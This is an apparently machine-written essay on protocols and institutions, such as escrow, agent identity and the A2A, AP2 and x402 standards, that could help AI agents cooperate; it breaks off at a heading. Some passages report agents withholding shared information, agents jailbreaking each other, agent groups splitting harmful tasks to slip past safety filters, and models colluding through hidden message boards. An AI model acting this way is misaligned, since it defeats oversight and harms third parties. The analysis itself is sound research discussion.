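# Protocols and institutions outside AI models as a way to make AI agents cooperate

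## Why capable agents fail to cooperate, and what lies outside the model

Protocols and institutions for AI agents are systems outside AI models that help agents working for different people deal with each other. They include escrow, agent identity, commitment registries, interaction protocols and dispute resolution. Developers can also try to make the models themselves more cooperative through training or instructions. People who prefer to work on the outside systems argue that these could help agents gain more from each other without any model becoming more capable.

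An AI agent is an AI model together with the memory, tools and software that let it act for a user. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could compare products in a web browser and buy one, whereas a chatbot only answers its user. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes this idea from economists' work on what people gain and risk when they delegate, and from the common law of agency, which determines when a principal is legally responsible for what an agent did.

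Two principals rarely want exactly the same thing, so agents that serve them faithfully will have different goals too. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, therefore expect well-aligned agents to show the same mixture of cooperation and competition as human society. Many of the resulting conflicts are social dilemmas, in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This helps the user a little, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table.

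### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard social dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists.

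Two firms' AI agents, A and B, might agree to swap data sets. Each can send clean data, which takes effort, or junk, which takes none. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, uses payoffs that fit this case. An agent that cooperates, here by sending clean data, loses 1, and the other agent gains 2. If each agent starts from 1, the outcomes are as follows, with A's payoff first.

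| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends clean data, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B sends junk, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do, and B's payoffs are the same. Two agents that reason correctly about their own payoffs therefore end with 1 each, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

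Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own move. A player who switches to cooperating while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting rises from 2 to 3. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Talk is not enough to make self-interested players cooperate, because the payoffs in the table stay the same even after both agents promise to send clean data. Something has to change the payoffs or the game around them.

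Better reasoning does not make agents cooperate in social dilemmas. In the CoopEval baseline, six language models played single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, under instructions to maximise their own points. The recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the six averaged 0.07. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had already reported that models trained to reason at length cooperate less in public goods games, where players pay into a shared pot. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without such reasoning defect too.

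The instructions matter here, because an agent told to care only about its own score, and that will never meet the other player again, is playing correctly when it defects. Cooperation rates differ in other set-ups. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models across 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas where the models could see earlier rounds, Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time and Google's 8 to 57%. A player that defects in a repeated game has something to lose in the next round, which probably explains part of the gap with CoopEval. Repetition cannot explain the differences between companies. On games of pure coordination, the same 25 models scored almost alike.

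How much a model cooperates also depends heavily on how the other player behaves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) against partners with fixed strategies. The models' average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Designers of outside mechanisms hope to use this dependence to make agents cooperate.

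Some failures to cooperate come from the model itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of one model. Each copy needed information held by the others to complete its tasks, lost nothing by sharing its own, and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered every request for information automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so its shortfall came mostly from copies withholding information rather than from inability to do the tasks. Both models date from 2025 and their successors may behave differently, but the experiment shows that agents may fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by cooperating.

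### Four causes of failure

The prisoner's dilemma isolates the temptation to defect. In a real market, agents face that temptation alongside other problems. Four causes of failed cooperation need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

An agent may have no way to bind itself. A buyer's agent might refuse to pay in advance because the seller's agent cannot commit to delivering once it has the money. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as a course of action that an actor could abandon only at a significant loss, or not at all, and call it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. The problem is much older than AI. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than war. Fearon finds that only two explanations hold under strict assumptions of rationality.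 States may be unable to commit to the settlement, or they may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent.

Hidden information can stop a deal even between agents that would keep their word. A buying agent turns down a sound used car because the selling agent would describe a bad one in the same terms, and an honest seller has no way to make its description believable. Bargaining over price can fail for a similar reason. If the seller's agent would accept anything above 60 and the buyer's agent would pay up to 80, a sale at 70 would suit both. But neither knows the other's limit, so the seller's agent holds out for 90 in the hope of a richer buyer, and the sale falls through. Holding out may not have been a mistake, since a higher price brings in more money if a buyer accepts it, though acceptance is less likely. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in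 AI may not fix such failures, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

Agents with identical goals can still fail to cooperate if they follow different conventions. For example, two self-driving cars trying to make way for an ambulance can block the road if one pulls left and the other pulls right. Hammond and colleagues reproduced this with two GPT-3.5 models, training one on the American practice of yielding to the right and the other on the Indian practice of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver gains by being the only one to depart from it, and the drivers need only a way to settle on the same one. Of the causes of failed cooperation, this is the most likely to become less common as models improve at communicating,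 although split-second decisions leave little time to talk.

There may also be no recourse after a breach. An agent pays another agent for a translation that never arrives, and its principal can find nobody to sue. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe how much ordinary trade depends on recourse. A firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and both sides need that assurance before they will sign a contract. AI agents have no comparable system of registration and identity. Recourse overlaps with commitment, since a party that expects to be held liable for a breach is already partly bound. But commitment doesn't remove the need for recourse, because an agent fully committed to delivering can still malfunction, and the other side then needs compensation more than a firmer promise.

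In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues had already divided the remedies in a similar way, into the abilities of the agents and the tools and institutions around them, and treated both as parts of one research field. In their account, cooperation requires understanding of other agents, communication, commitments and institutions. Their examples come from driving. In busy traffic, one car will make room for another to cross several lanes only if the other commits to moving along and not staying in its lane.

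### What lies outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes system-level interventions from agent infrastructure. A system-level intervention changes the AI system itself, for example when a developer trains the model further, filters its training data or gives it a different prompt. Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have there. Those surroundings include other agents, people, online services, and legal and economic institutions.

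Chan and colleagues use road safety as an analogy, in which driver training is a system-level intervention, and traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. A traffic light regulates drivers of any skill level without making them better at driving. Drivers still need training to understand the light, and Chan and colleagues treat the two approaches as complements. In a talk, *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan also presented infrastructure as a backup for when an agent's training fails. An agent running a scam has to reach its victim and arrange a transfer, so it fails if others refuse to deal with it.

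This definition of infrastructure excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. It also excludes laws and regulators, although infrastructure can help apply laws, as a licence plate helps police enforce a speed limit. Tools are harder to classify because they are part of what lets an agent act, but Chan and colleagues place them in the agent's environment. On that view, an escrow service that an agent reaches through a payment tool lies outside the agent, even though access to it changes what the agent can do.

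Infrastructure in this sense has three functions. Attribution ties actions and other facts to a particular agent or to the person behind it, for example through an ID that links an agent to its principal's legal identity. Interaction covers the means by which agents deal with others, including communication protocols, separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers that let a person stop an action, and commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible. Response deals with harm that has already begun, through incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's action, such as a mistaken payment.

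The table matches the five devices in the proposal to the causes of failure they mainly address, and to the nearest of these functions.

| Device | What it does | Cause it addresses | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Holds payment until a stated condition is met | No way to bind oneself | Interaction |
| Agent identity | Links an agent to its principal and its past conduct | Hidden information; no recourse | Attribution |
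| Commitment registry | Publishes commitments for others to check before acting | No way to bind oneself | Interaction |
| Interaction protocol | Sets common rules for messages, offers and payments | No shared convention | Interaction |
| Dispute resolution | Decides who broke an agreement and what remedy is due | No recourse | Response |

These devices only partly match the catalogue by Chan and colleagues. They name escrow as a commitment device, but the catalogue has no entry for commitment registries, and its closest entry to dispute resolution is the rollback. A rollback can return a buyer's money, but somebody still has to decide whether the buyer deserves it back. The devices also depend on one another. A registry shows what an agent has promised, but the promise binds only if the agent loses something by breaking it, such as a deposit or a good record. The threat of a bad record does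 little to deter an agent that can come back under a new name.

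## The argument that infrastructure adds cooperation but not capability

Developers could try to fix failed cooperation inside the model, by training agents to understand each other better and to make promises that others believe. But the same skills help an agent to cheat and threaten. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, says in its mission statement that an agent that understands others can cooperate with them more easily, but can also deceive and manipulate them. It adds that an agent that can commit to honouring an agreement may be able to commit to a threat in the same way.

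Some skills that help agents cooperate also help them exploit each other. A buyer's agent that can work out that a seller would accept anything above 60 knows whether a deal is possible, but it can also offer 61 and keep nearly all of the gain. Dafoe and colleagues find the same overlap in communication. Where interests partly conflict, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest and to notice when others lie, and both abilities are also useful to a deceiver. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats deception between AI agents as a measurable capability that includes the ability to identify what the target cannot check. An honest agent also needs that ability in order to know what proof to offer.

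The Foundation's online course, in a unit called *Back-fire Risks*, adds punishment to the list. Agents cannot uphold a norm without a way to penalise those who break it, but extortionists also rely on penalties. The course advises great care with all skills that give an agent influence over others, since they would make a misaligned system much more dangerous.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's response is to aim for differential progress, which means advancing beneficial capabilities or safeguards faster than harmful or dual-use ones (those that serve both good and bad ends). The usual example is that fewer people die on the roads if seat belts arrive before fast cars. At the Foundation's seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that even skills central to cooperation can reduce social welfare. They wanted the Foundation to favour skills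 that robustly raise welfare over dangerously dual-use ones. Judging whether a project does this requires defining and measuring cooperative intelligence, and they presented early work on both.

It is hard to say which skills qualify. The Foundation acknowledges in its course that there is no clear answer yet to what differential development would look like in this field, partly because people struggle to identify safety technologies for dangers that have not yet appeared. Under an earlier grant area, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Foundation invited research on how far such development is possible.

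If nobody can cleanly separate agents' good skills from their bad ones, developers could leave the skills alone and use infrastructure to change the agents' surroundings. Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested that trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations might help honest communication more than deception. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats these suggestions as examples of differential progress, but it counts them as advances in communication *capabilities*. The reason both works give for preferring these devices is that they favour honesty. Another possible reason is that they leave the models unchanged, but that reason needs a longer argument.

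### The premises and where they come from

The argument has four premises.

1. Many failures to cooperate come from the situation that agents are in, and not from a lack of skill.
2. Infrastructure changes that situation.
3. Building infrastructure leaves the models unchanged.
4. What leaves the models unchanged does not add dangerous capability.

The conclusion is that infrastructure is a safer way to gain cooperation than training models to be better at it.

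Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a research agenda that the Foundation published in September 2026, is the closest source for the first three premises. Tewolde, who co-led the CoopEval benchmark, holds that failures between agents do not result only from insufficient reasoning. He then asks how designers can change a strategic interaction, rather than the agents' goals, so that rational agents can cooperate. Instructions and training can help when companies use them. But someone who runs an open platform cannot assume that every visiting agent received the same moral instruction, or that an agent told to sacrifice its own payoff will still do so under stronger pressure to score well. Experiments that keep the models fixed and change only the rules give some support to premises 1 and 2.

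Tewolde defines a cooperation mechanism as infrastructure that makes mutually beneficial outcomes stable without changing the agents' preferences. Such a mechanism might change whom an agent meets, what it knows about them, or which agreements it can enter. Tewolde's definition is slightly weaker than premise 3, which concerns the whole model and not only its preferences. Chan and colleagues' definition covers the rest of the model, because they count something as agent infrastructure only if it is external to the agent.

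The idea of getting agents to cooperate through rules outside them is older than language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces it through two decades of research on multi-agent systems, in which researchers concluded that autonomous agents coordinate well only under explicit institutions that do not depend on how each agent is built. One system from that period, AMELI, relayed interactions between agents and sanctioned those that broke rules.

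Premise 4 and the conclusion are reconstructions. Neither Tewolde nor the Foundation's mission statement claims that infrastructure adds no dangerous capability. Tewolde lists related questions as unresolved, including whether mechanisms that enable useful cooperation also help agents collude against third parties, and whether stronger agents can exploit weaker ones under these mechanisms. But the argument needs something like premise 4, because the first three premises give a reason to expect more cooperation from infrastructure and no reason to think it is safer than the alternative.

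The conclusion also assumes that training models to cooperate is dangerous, since otherwise infrastructure would not be *safer*. Dafoe and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, suggesting that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. If everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They admit that this argument works best for coercion that merely transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, which is less reassuring. The argument also requires the gains to be widely shared, and a company that trains a better negotiator has no obvious reason to share it with its rivals.

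### Three meanings of capability

Whether premise 4 is true depends on which kind of capability one has in mind.

| Sense | What it means | Status of premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | What a model can do with a fixed set of tools and surroundings | Nearly true by definition |
| Effective capability | What an agent can get done in a given environment, with the infrastructure available there | Open question of fact |
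| Group capability | What a set of agents can get done together that none could do alone | Open question of fact |

Suppose testers give a model the same browser, files and time limit before and after somebody launches an escrow service. The model's score should not change, because the test holds the surroundings fixed and so leaves out the escrow service. In this sense, premise 4 is almost certain to hold unless the infrastructure somehow leads to a change in the model itself, which premise 3 rules out. But premise 4 then offers little reassurance, because agents do harm in the surroundings where people deploy them, and those now include the escrow service.

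Effective capability is closer to what people worry about. In the data swap, agent A could always send clean data, but it had no way to get clean data from B. Under a contract that penalizes sending junk, A can get it, and its payoff rises from 1 to 2 even though neither model has changed.

The contract was meant to produce this increase in effective capability. So infrastructure that succeeds in raising cooperation will almost always raise effective capability in some respect, and premise 4 is defensible only because it includes the word "dangerous". Its defenders have to show that the added abilities are mostly harmless, and whether they are will vary from device to device. An escrow service that lets strangers trade data sets may also let them trade stolen passwords, unless the operator checks what they are selling or who they are.

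A defender might reply that infrastructure changes what agents choose to do, not what they are able to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, calls these propensities and capabilities. An agent may be capable of deception without tending to deceive. The contract does seem to change B's propensities, since B could always have sent clean data and now has a reason to. But what A can achieve depends on how B tends to behave, so by making B more reliable, the contract gives A a capability it lacked.

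Group capability raises the same issue on a larger scale. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, part of a 2026 call for research proposals, the Foundation and its partners ask for tests of whether combinations of agents have dangerous capabilities that the individual agents lack. For example, a group might split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts so that no single agent's safety filter catches it. The funders also want models of how collective capabilities vary with the number of agents, the tools available and which agents interact, all of which infrastructure can change.

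*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) takes the stronger view that designing institutions means organising the conditions under which collective capabilities emerge, rather than placing external constraints on individual agents. If that is right, infrastructure routinely adds to a group's capability, and the only open question is how dangerous the added capability is.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) say that how much agents cooperate depends roughly on how much they want to and whether they have the preconditions for it. These preconditions include communication channels, reputation systems and commitment devices. Agents that lack only the preconditions will cooperate once they have them, on whatever they wanted to cooperate on. Perrault and Wilder also say that coordination dramatically amplifies the impact of agents. They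 mention recent security incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another, and ask whether near-identical copies found this easy because they could guess where to set up message boards that the others would see.

Infrastructure alone has made some human groups more capable. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cryptocurrencies, the dark web and the reputation systems used there help criminals to cooperate. A drug dealer who joins such a market can do business with buyers who would otherwise have no reason to trust a stranger, without becoming more skilled or persuasive. This is a counterexample to premise 4 as a general rule, because nobody's individual abilities had to change. It doesn't show that infrastructure for AI agents will do more harm than good, any more than it shows that payment systems in general do.

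### Four hard cases for premise 3

Premise 3 looks more secure, since agent infrastructure is outside the agent by definition. But some devices are borderline cases, and others can lead to later changes in models.

A payment interface is infrastructure, but it is also a tool that adds to what the agent can do. Chan and colleagues themselves mention commitment devices among the tools that could make an agent more reliable or useful. Interfaces built for agents can have the same effect through simpler navigation, shorter delays and looser limits on the number of requests.

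The defender can reply that premise 3 is about the model, and that adding infrastructure leaves its weights, the numbers a developer sets through training, unchanged. Infrastructure is also easier to reverse than training. A service can close its agent interface during an incident and stay open to people, whereas a developer cannot recall a skill from a model that others have already downloaded. This reply seems right, so premise 3 still holds. But the agent can do more than before, and this gain in effective capability raises the same problem for premise 4. The gain may be temporary, because Chan and colleagues think agents could soon manage with websites built for humans.

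A harder problem arises if developers later train their models on a protocol. A developer could use an agent marketplace's records of offers, promises and disputes as training data, or let a model practise in a copy of the marketplace. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses institutions that developers can design into the training process. One of its examples is the prediction market, where participants bet on future events, so that a model's feedback comes from actual outcomes rather than a measure it can game. A model trained in a marketplace might learn to keep agreements, but it might also learn which promises others tend to believe and when it would gain from breaking one. Dafoe and colleagues warn that when agents learn to cooperate under competitive pressure, it may be hard to avoid training them in coercion as well.

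The best reply is that training a model on a protocol's records is a separate decision by a different party. A developer who wants a shrewder negotiator could use records of human bargaining instead, and nobody would say that the people who bargained had changed the model. That settles who is responsible, but someone deciding whether to build the protocol should still count its foreseeable effects, and training is foreseeable when developers lack realistic examples of agents dealing with each other. Premise 3 can therefore be true when a protocol launches and misleading a few years later. But the effect need not be bad. A marketplace that penalises cheating is probably a better place to train a model than one that rewards it, as long as the model learns to be honest and not merely to avoid detection.

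Some infrastructure contains an AI model. Chan and colleagues imagine two users whose agents agree to a trade that will be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). They suggest that the third party could be an automatic monitoring system. In discussing human oversight of agents, they also note that more capable AI monitors cost more to run and that less capable ones may catch less. If the same is true of arbiters, dispute resolution will improve as models improve, which makes it harder to claim that cooperation can increase without any model becoming more capable.

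Often the third party doesn't need to be an AI model. The mediator in CoopEval chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it based on which others have also delegated, and a few lines of ordinary code can apply this rule. When a dispute depends on messy facts, an existing model can serve as arbiter, with no power except to return a verdict. The parties' own models don't change. This defence works as long as existing models judge well enough. If developers start training models specifically to detect lies and hidden instructions, they will be adding capability, and those models would probably be better at writing them too.

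In the last case, an agent commits itself by handing its decision to a sub-agent whose code others can check. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described the underlying idea in 2004 and called it "program equilibrium". In the data swap, each principal can submit a short program that reads the other side's program, then sends clean data if the two are identical and junk if they aren't. If both submit this program, each gets 2. A principal who submits anything else receives junk and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

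Here the binding happens inside an agent, although a subordinate one. Chan and colleagues mention a still more awkward variant, a commitment device that works by modifying an agent's weights so that it will take the promised action. By their own distinction this is a system-level intervention and not infrastructure, and premise 3 is simply false of it. (They point out a practical weakness as well, which is that the user could shut the agent down.)

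Premise 3 has a good defence when the sub-agents are ordinary code, because the model that negotiated the deal has not changed and the new element is an outside way to prove that the code shown is the code that will run. But the negotiating agent can now bind itself, which is one of the two skills that the Foundation's mission statement identifies as dangerous. A program can carry out a threat as dependably as a promise, and it matters little to the target whether the sender learned to commit in training or got the ability from an outside service.

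### The Foundation's choice in 2026

In June 2026 the Foundation announced the $10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety, together with the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and with support from Google.org. Agent infrastructure is one of the fund's priority areas. The funders chose to test and strengthen existing infrastructure rather than replace it.

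*Strengthening Agent Infrastructure* explains the funders' choice. Protocols such as A2A, which Google introduced so that agents can communicate with one another, are spreading quickly but tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security. A protocol becomes more valuable as more people use it, and users find it hard to leave once they have built on it, so a new and safer rival would struggle to displace it. Safety features therefore need to be added soon. The funders are looking for work on agent identity, reputation systems that resist manipulation, dispute resolution, and commitments, including those made through sub-agents with checkable code. They are especially interested in commitment designs that limit the damage, such as promises that bind each side only if the other is also bound, and they ask for defences against threats.

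The funding rules do not rely on premise 4. Under *Out-of-Scope Topics*, the funders exclude work aimed mainly at increasing agents' individual or collective capabilities, including their general capacity to cooperate, unless it has a clear safety motivation. A proposal whose main result is a better-performing system, with a safety analysis added afterwards, does not qualify, however it is framed. An escrow design that mostly helped agents trade more would presumably be excluded, even though it left every model unchanged. The selection criteria in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* also require applicants to show that some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

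That last requirement suggests a more modest case for infrastructure than the four premises do. A member of the Foundation's staff accepts in *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post, that cooperative skills are potentially dangerous, but observes that they are being developed outside the field anyway. The field's job is then to study them and steer their development. Much the same is true of infrastructure. Chan and colleagues expect companies to build commitment devices for profit, because these make deals possible. If payment and messaging systems for agents will be built regardless, spending money to secure them adds less to what agents can do than spending it to build new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends agent infrastructure for security and monitoring, which remain good reasons even if infrastructure also makes agents more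 capable.

Security work can still increase effective capability, because people use systems more when they trust them. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the protocol that protects data travelling between a browser and a website. Secure payments over HTTPS made possible an online market worth trillions of dollars. If agent protocols become equally trustworthy, people will probably let agents handle far more money and make far more decisions.

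## Interaction protocols: how agents find, address and pay each other

An interaction protocol is an agreed set of messages, with rules about when an agent may send each one and what it means. At an auction, for example, a raised hand counts as a bid only while the lot is open, and it binds the bidder to pay. AI agents that deal with strangers need similar rules in a form that software can read.

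The four protocols below each handle a different part of how agents interact. Each began at one company, which later handed it over to a shared body.

| Protocol | What it standardises | Origin | Current version | Steward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A (Agent2Agent) | How one agent finds another and gives it a task | Google, April 2025 | 1.0 (March 2026) | Agentic AI Foundation |
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | How an agent uses tools and data | Anthropic, November 2024 | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation |
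| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | How an agent proves that its user authorised a purchase | Google, September 2025 | 0.2 | FIDO Alliance |
| x402 | How software pays over the web | Coinbase, May 2025 | 2 (December 2025) | x402 Foundation |

The Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation are part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords.

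### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy two concert tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m., for at most 200 dollars. Google uses a similar example, limited-run tickets, to explain what the latest version of AP2 is for.

The shopping agent first has to find a seller. An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on its website that describes its skills and how to reach it. The card reveals nothing about the agent's model, tools or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The shopping agent sends a message asking for two seats, and the seller's agent opens a task with its own ID number.

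The seller's agent now looks up free seats through MCP. It sends the seat database's server a request that names the tool to use and gives the details of the search. In the July 2026 version of MCP, each request carries all the protocol information the server needs, so the server doesn't have to store earlier requests. If a tool needs a confirmation partway through, the server sends back a question, and the agent repeats the request with the answer attached.

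An A2A task starts as submitted and then becomes working. It may pause because the seller's agent needs authorisation or more information, such as whether the buyer wants seats in the stalls or the balcony. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and any message sent to it after that produces an error. A pause for authorisation doesn't itself permit anything. Credentials should also be sent through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read the messages passed along it.

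The seller then has to know that the user allowed this purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* handles this with mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Before going to bed, the user approved two "open" mandates, one limiting the purchase and one limiting the payment. The approval screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The mandates include the shopping agent's public key so no other agent can use them.

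At 3 a.m. the seller signs a checkout that lists the seats and the price. The shopping agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact checkout and presents them together with the open ones. AP2's *Flow Examples* set out the checks that follow:

1. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment limits and issues a payment token.
2. The seller checks that the tickets fall within the limits on the purchase.
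3. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
4. The processor and the seller each send back a signed receipt.

If the purchase does not clearly fit the limits, the seller can return an error that brings the user back to approve it in person.

The money can move by card or through x402, and AP2 includes sample code for both. x402 is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that was long unused. When the buyer's software requests something, the server replies with this code, a price and the accepted ways to pay. The buyer signs a payment, often in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request. A third party called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the money.

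*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes three ways to pay under x402. The buyer can pay the advertised price, or authorise a maximum and let the seller charge for actual use. A buyer that makes many small purchases can instead deposit a sum once and sign a voucher for each request. The seller later redeems the vouchers together.

### What a shared protocol adds to cooperation

The clearest benefit of these protocols is a common convention. Before A2A, engineers in finance and supply chains had to write custom code for every pair of agent systems that needed to work together, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Connecting 20 systems to one another this way takes 190 separate integrations, while a single standard takes 20 implementations. Once most systems use the standard, no system gains by abandoning it on its own, as with the rule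 that drivers yield to an ambulance.

Agent cards also make it somewhat easier to find a partner. But A2A has no standard registry, so an agent must already know a seller's address or rely on somebody's catalogue. Ghumare also points out that a card describes skills only through names, tags and examples. The shopping agent's model still has to judge whether "concert tickets" means original tickets or resale.

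A shared protocol also leaves a clearer record. The signed checkout fixes the price and the receipts show who accepted what, which helps anyone who later has to settle a dispute or rate the seller. But the record has gaps, because a job may pass through A2A to an agent that then uses MCP, and each layer keeps separate logs.

But none of this gives an agent a reason to keep its word. Suppose the two agents from the data swap arrange it over A2A. The agent that does the work reports the task's state, so B can send junk and mark its task as completed. B still gets 3 and A gets 0, and both have followed the protocol. AP2 mainly assures the seller that the buyer's agent has permission to buy, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

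x402 leaves the buyer more exposed. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* notes that in all three payment schemes, the seller's right to the money depends only on the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounts. No scheme holds the money back until the seller delivers, and a buyer cannot reverse a payment of the advertised price. These protocols help when agents lack a shared convention, but in a social dilemma they leave the payoffs almost as they were.

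### Protocols whose messages create commitments

Munindar Singh and other researchers on multi-agent systems have long worked on protocols in which a message can create a commitment. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. A seller who quotes 180 dollars for two tickets commits to sending them if the buyer pays that price. Payment makes the commitment unconditional, and sending the tickets discharges it. Anyone who has seen the messages and knows whether the tickets arrived can work out who owes what.

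A2A's task states show how far the work has got but not what anyone owes. Messages can be free text, so one model may read "we'll take those seats" as an acceptance and another as an expression of interest. AP2's mandates are more precise, since each has a defined meaning that a program can check.

In *Kiko*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) continue the older line of research. They object that earlier commitment-based systems either kept all commitments in a central store or mishandled messages that arrived late or out of order. Their protocols place rules on information instead. In their example, a buyer asks for a quote, the seller names a price, and the buyer replies with "buy" or "reject". Each purchase has an ID, and each ID can have only one item, one price and one outcome.

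If the buyer asks about a ball under ID 10, the seller cannot quote for a hat under the same ID. The buyer cannot send both "buy" and "reject", because both messages set the outcome. An adapter program compares the messages an agent wants to send with those it has sent and received, and blocks any set that contains a contradiction. The rules depend on what an agent knows, not on the order in which messages arrive, so the protocol works even on a network that loses or reorders them.

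This is a stronger guarantee than A2A provides. A2A's rules stop an agent from reopening a finished task, but not from quoting two prices for the same seats. Still, the guarantee covers only messages, and only those from agents whose programmers use the adapter. The example protocol ends when the buyer sends "buy", and does not make the seller post the ball. A commitment-based protocol would at least show that the seller was in breach, though someone would still have to penalize the breach.

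The newer protocols probably leave the meaning of messages so open because language models can interpret free text. This makes it easier to connect agents that nobody designed to work together, but what they have agreed to is sometimes unclear.

### Adoption and lock-in

A messaging protocol is useless to its first user. Chan and colleagues contrast this with oversight layers and rollbacks, which help a company control its own agents even if few others adopt them. A protocol therefore spreads fastest when a large platform brings many users at once. Huawei has made A2A the link between its phone assistant and the apps on HarmonyOS, and more than 150 organisations support A2A. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month, although automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson,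 2025) reports that x402 had handled over 100 million payments by December 2025. These figures don't measure how often agents working for different people deal with each other, which is what matters for cooperation.

Messaging between agents has moved towards one standard, A2A, into which IBM merged its rival protocol in August 2025. Commerce has more competing standards. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for payments between machines. In October, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported on another open standard, developed with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Stripe also belongs to the x402 Foundation and co-wrote a separate payment protocol, which suggests that large companies are backing several standards at once. PYMNTS's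 *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that several protocols will survive as layers of one system. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are already working to make their protocols compatible.

Changes to a protocol make extra work for its users, even those who never switch to another. Version 1.0 of A2A broke every program written to read messages from version 0.3, and developers using JavaScript waited four months for a finished toolkit. Shared ownership reduces the risk that one company will make such changes to suit itself. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists freedom from lock-in among the aims of the x402 Foundation, whose 40 members include Google, Visa and Mastercard. But users of an open standard can still come to depend on one operator. Cloudflare's examples for x402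 all use a facilitator run by Coinbase, although developers can choose another.

### Usefulness before security

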